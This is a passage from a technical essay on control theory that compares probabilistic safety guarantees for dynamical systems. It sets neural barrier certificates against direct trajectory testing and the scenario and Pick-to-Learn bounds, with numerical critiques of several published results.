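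This argument uses convexity instead of a Lipschitz constant. The length |Aₛx| is a convex function of x, so if it is at most γ at the good directions, it is also at most γ at every weighted average of them. These averages fill a ball of some radius δ below 1. If they missed a point inside this ball, the violating directions would include an entire cap of the sphere and, by homogeneity, the opposite cap too. For small enough δ, the two caps together would exceed mε, the largest share of the sphere that the violating directions can occupy.

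For any unit vector x, the point δx therefore satisfies |Aₛ(δx)| ≤ γ, which gives |Aₛx| ≤ γ/δ. If γ is less than δ, every step multiplies the length of the state by at most γ/δ < 1, so every trajectory converges to the origin regardless of the order in which the matrices are applied.

With mε = 10⁻⁴, δ is almost exactly 1 in two dimensions, 0.98 in six and 0.91 in ten. In ten dimensions, it is therefore enough for the sampled steps to shrink the state by a factor below 0.91. In a hundred dimensions, δ falls to about 0.38.

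The number of samples also stays manageable. A quadratic function of ten variables has 55 coefficients, and for two matrices and γ fixed in advance, the simple scenario formula requires about three million transitions at β = 10⁻⁹. If the learned function has elongated level sets, the same argument works in coordinates that turn them into spheres. The share of violating directions may be larger in those coordinates, which would lower δ.

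Monotonicity can also replace a Lipschitz constant. In the monotone systems that Samari and colleagues describe, two trajectories that start in a certain order stay in that order. If the order compares states coordinate by coordinate, the trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of a box of initial states bracket all the others from that box, in any number of dimensions. In the price model, a higher price today always means a higher price tomorrow, so the run that starts at 0.6 stays above every run that starts lower. If it stays below 2.6 for T steps, those lower runs do too.

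## How the guarantees compare in numbers, and with testing trajectories directly

The simplest way to bound the failure probability uses no certificate. The engineer fixes the controller, draws N initial states from the real initial distribution, runs the system from each for T steps and counts the runs that become unsafe. If r of them do, the bound ε is the solution of

Σ (j = 0 to r) C(N, j) · ε^j · (1−ε)^(N−j) = β.

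The left-hand side is the chance of seeing at most r unsafe runs if each run is unsafe with probability ε. With confidence 1−β, the failure probability is at most ε. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the tightest bound available from a set of test data.

The bound holds even though r is known only after the runs. Let p be the true failure probability, and let r* be the largest r for which the computed ε(r) is below p. Since ε(r) grows with r, the bound fails only when there are r* or fewer unsafe runs. If the true failure probability were ε(r*), the chance of this would be exactly β. Since p is higher than ε(r*), the chance is smaller, so the bound fails with probability at most β.

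If no run is unsafe, the equation reduces to (1−ε)^N = β. With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 0.011, and a single unsafe run would raise it to 0.014. The calculation doesn't involve the number of state variables, the smoothness of f or the form of the controller.

### The price of a neural certificate

In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard and colleagues compare this test with their neural certificates, using 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵. Their main example is a linear system with two state variables and a horizon of 100 steps. They also test a system with eight variables, and a version of the main example with a larger unsafe set that some trajectories enter. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

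| Property | Certificate bound | Time (seconds) | Direct bound | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 0.025 | 4,495 | 0.018 | 10 |
| Safety | 0.036 | 1,071 | 0.018 | 47 |
| Reaching a goal safely | 0.034 | 1,857 | 0.018 | 29 |
| Safety, eight variables | 0.020 | 72 | 0.018 | 6 |
| Safety, partly unsafe system | 0.276 | 3,631 | 0.047 | 4 |

The direct bounds are 0.018 instead of 0.011 because their formula has β/N on the right-hand side. Rickard and colleagues divide by N to allow for the unknown number of unsafe runs, but the argument above shows this is unnecessary. Without the division, the direct bound is 0.011 in the first four rows and about 0.037 in the last, where roughly 14 of the 1,000 runs were unsafe.

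In every row, the direct test is faster and gives the smaller bound. Both bounds support a trajectory-level guarantee for new runs from the same initial distribution. The certificate bound limits how often a new trajectory breaks the certificate's conditions, which is a larger event than becoming unsafe because a trajectory can break them and stay safe. The bound implies the safety claim only if the initial-set and unsafe-set conditions also hold between the points checked in training.

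The certificate bound is larger because it grows with the size of the compression set, the group of trajectories that determines the certificate. By the formula given earlier, a bound of 0.020 corresponds to two trajectories, 0.036 to about ten, and 0.276 to about 200. So on the partly unsafe system, the certificate depends on about a fifth of the data, although only about 1.4% of trajectories are unsafe. Most of the trajectories the algorithm discards are therefore safe.

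According to Rickard and colleagues, using a certificate makes the bound only marginally looser when N is large enough. That is true of the absolute difference. With 10,000 trajectories and a compression set of ten, the bound would be about 0.0037 with a certificate and 0.0012 with direct testing. But the ratio would still be slightly more than three, and on a harder problem the compression set might grow with N.

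### Safety for all trajectories or for most

The method of Nejati and colleagues combines sampled transitions with a Lipschitz constant and is meant to give a stronger guarantee. When Rickard and colleagues applied it to a two-variable jet engine model, it needed 257,149 pairs of successive states and 521 seconds to establish, with 99% confidence, that every trajectory from the initial set stays safe over the horizon.

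For the same model, their own method used 1,000 trajectories and took 594 seconds. They report ε = 0.00099 at the same confidence, but 1,000 trajectories are too few to support a value that small. Even if all 1,000 runs were safe, a direct test would give a bound of 0.0046 at 99% confidence, and a bound of 0.001 would require 4,603 safe runs. Their formula returns 0.00099 for an empty compression set if β = 0.99, which means a confidence of 1%. With β = 0.01, it returns about 0.0073.

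One method therefore guarantees safety for all trajectories and the other for about 99% of them, both with 99% confidence. The difference in data is also smaller than the difference in sample counts, because each trajectory contains many transitions. If the runs had 100 steps each, as in the main example, they would contain 100,000 transitions in total. Rickard and colleagues call the savings in samples and computing time significant, but their own method took slightly longer.

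The claim about all trajectories also depends on Lipschitz constants that had to be estimated, and the 99% confidence doesn't account for the chance that an estimate is too low.

Establishing the stronger claim was impractical for a system with four state variables. By their calculation, the method of Nejati and colleagues would guarantee a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰ even with 10¹⁹ samples. With 1,000 trajectories, the neural certificate gave ε = 0.020 at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵. This bound allows up to 2% of trajectories to be unsafe, so it doesn't establish the stronger claim.

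### A small ε for states

Kong and colleagues' experiments show why a smaller ε does not necessarily mean a stronger safety claim. In five dimensions, the full check took about 114,000 seconds and proved that the noisy system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 0.95 from every initial state. The result has no confidence parameter or time limit because the check covers the whole state space.

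In ten dimensions, the sampling method took 94 seconds with a million states and gave ε = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. This is only a state-level guarantee. The method also returned a success probability of 0.999994, but that figure is valid only if the violation set is empty. The proven 0.95 in five dimensions is a much stronger result, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling method gives the weaker guarantee.

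A smaller ε doesn't mean that the system is less difficult. With a million samples, the method gave an ε of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for a five-dimensional system and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for a two-dimensional system of the same family. The five-dimensional certificate had 16 neurons in its last hidden layer, compared with 64 for the two-dimensional one, so its scenario program had fewer decision variables.

Direct testing could establish a trajectory-level guarantee for the ten-dimensional system with few runs. If 405 simulated runs all reached the goal safely, the failure probability would be at most 5% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. A run cannot fail after it reaches the goal, so the bound would hold without a time limit. Lowering the bound to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ would require about 159,000 runs, all successful. Unlike the full check's guarantee, this bound would only be an average over initial states.

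The next table lists the statement that each number supports.

| Result | Number | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test, two variables | 0.011 | At most this share of new trajectories becomes unsafe within the horizon |
| Neural certificate of Rickard and colleagues, two variables | 0.036 | At most this share of new trajectories breaks the certificate's conditions |
| Method of Nejati and colleagues, jet engine | 257,149 samples | Every trajectory from the initial set stays safe over the horizon, if the Lipschitz constants are correct |
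| Full check by Kong and colleagues, five dimensions | 0.95 | The system reaches the goal safely with at least this probability from every initial state |
| Sampled check by Kong and colleagues, ten dimensions | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | At most this share of sampled states violates the conditions |

### What a certificate adds

Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that the direct test is a valid alternative for anyone who only wants a bound on failures. They argue that a certificate is still "interesting per se" and could help engineers design controllers. They compare it to a Lyapunov function, which turns a property of trajectories into a property of a single function.

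A barrier certificate can show where trajectories go, whereas testing trajectories directly gives only a failure rate. Samari and colleagues describe the certificate as having a level set that separates the initial states from the unsafe ones. If the certificate's conditions hold everywhere, the region on the initial side contains every state the system can reach.

This picture is less exact with a sampled certificate. The conditions of Rickard and colleagues allow B to rise a little at each step, so a safe trajectory may cross the surface where B = 0. Their bound supports the claim that at least a fraction 1−ε of trajectories stay for T steps in the region where B is below its lowest value on the unsafe set. If the engineer later declares other states outside that region unsafe, the same bound covers them.

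A direct test can provide some of this flexibility. An engineer who lists 100 possible unsafe sets before looking at the runs can test them all on the same data by dividing β by 100. With 1,000 runs and no failures, the bound for each set rises only from 0.011 to 0.016.

### Beyond the simulated horizon

Certificates have a clearer advantage when safety must last indefinitely. In their paper on infinite-time safety, Wu and colleagues point out that the simulated horizon limits any method based on sampled trajectories. They combine a verified invariant set with sampled disturbances to avoid this limit.

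The method first computes a set S of safe states that the system never leaves, whatever the disturbance. This step uses f and the known range of the disturbances, so it needs no sampling. The method then looks for a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe region and grows by a factor of at least γ > 1 at every step until the state enters S. The scenario theorem gives an upper bound of ε on the probability of a disturbance that breaks this growth condition at any safe state outside S.

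Suppose h never exceeds H at safe states outside S, and the trajectory starts at a state where h is at least b > 0. Since h can't keep growing past H, the trajectory must enter S within

K = ⌊log_γ(H/b)⌋ + 1

steps, unless a harmful disturbance occurs first. The system therefore stays safe forever with probability at least (1−ε)^K. For example, γ = 1.1 and H/b = 10 give K = 25, and with ε = 0.001 the probability is at least 0.975. This holds from every state where h is at least b, with a single confidence level for all of them.

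The method needs a known, continuous f and a full verification of S. Wu and colleagues study a setting where the safe region is closed and bounded and the disturbances can come arbitrarily close to any point in their range. They prove that if the safe region contains no invariant set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every initial state. Safe runs of any finite length can't rule out that the probability is zero.

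### Certificates in controller design

Kong and colleagues provide evidence that certificates can help design controllers. They train a controller and a certificate together, using a loss that measures how far the certificate's conditions fail in each cell of the state space. The controller affects the certificate's expected rate of change, so the loss can be used to work out how to change the controller. Testing trajectories directly would only measure how often the controller fails.

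They did this for four systems with two or three state variables. Training took about five minutes for a pendulum and nearly 23 hours for a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft. In each case the certificate proved a success probability of at least 0.95, and every simulated run succeeded. These results come from the full check over cells, so they don't show that a sampled certificate would work as well.

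Rickard and colleagues leave controller design to future work. One of their certificates could lead to a better controller, but a guarantee for that controller would require new runs or a new proof.

Engineers can also design a controller from data and bound its failure probability without a certificate. The Pick-to-Learn method of Paccagnan and colleagues starts with a controller and a data set of random conditions, such as disturbance sequences. It finds the condition the controller handles worst, adds it to a training set, retrains the controller and repeats until the controller is safe under all the remaining conditions. The engineer must be able to simulate each new controller under the same conditions.

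The bound depends on the size of the final training set. With 1,000 conditions and β = 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 0.020 if the training set contains two of them and 0.035 if it contains ten. Holding back half the data for a direct test would give a bound of 0.023 if no test run failed, but would leave only 500 conditions for the design.

The search for a certificate can also fail. Samari and colleagues note that a failed search does not show whether the system is safe, because for nonlinear systems the certificate conditions are usually sufficient but not necessary for safety. Testing trajectories directly gives a bound whatever the outcome of the runs.

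When the controller is fixed, the engineer can use the same trajectories to train a certificate and to test safety directly, because training the certificate doesn't change the system. In the safety example, the same 1,000 trajectories give a bound of 0.036 on the probability that a trajectory violates the certificate's conditions and a bound of 0.011 on the probability that a trajectory is unsafe. The two bounds hold together with confidence at least 1−2β.
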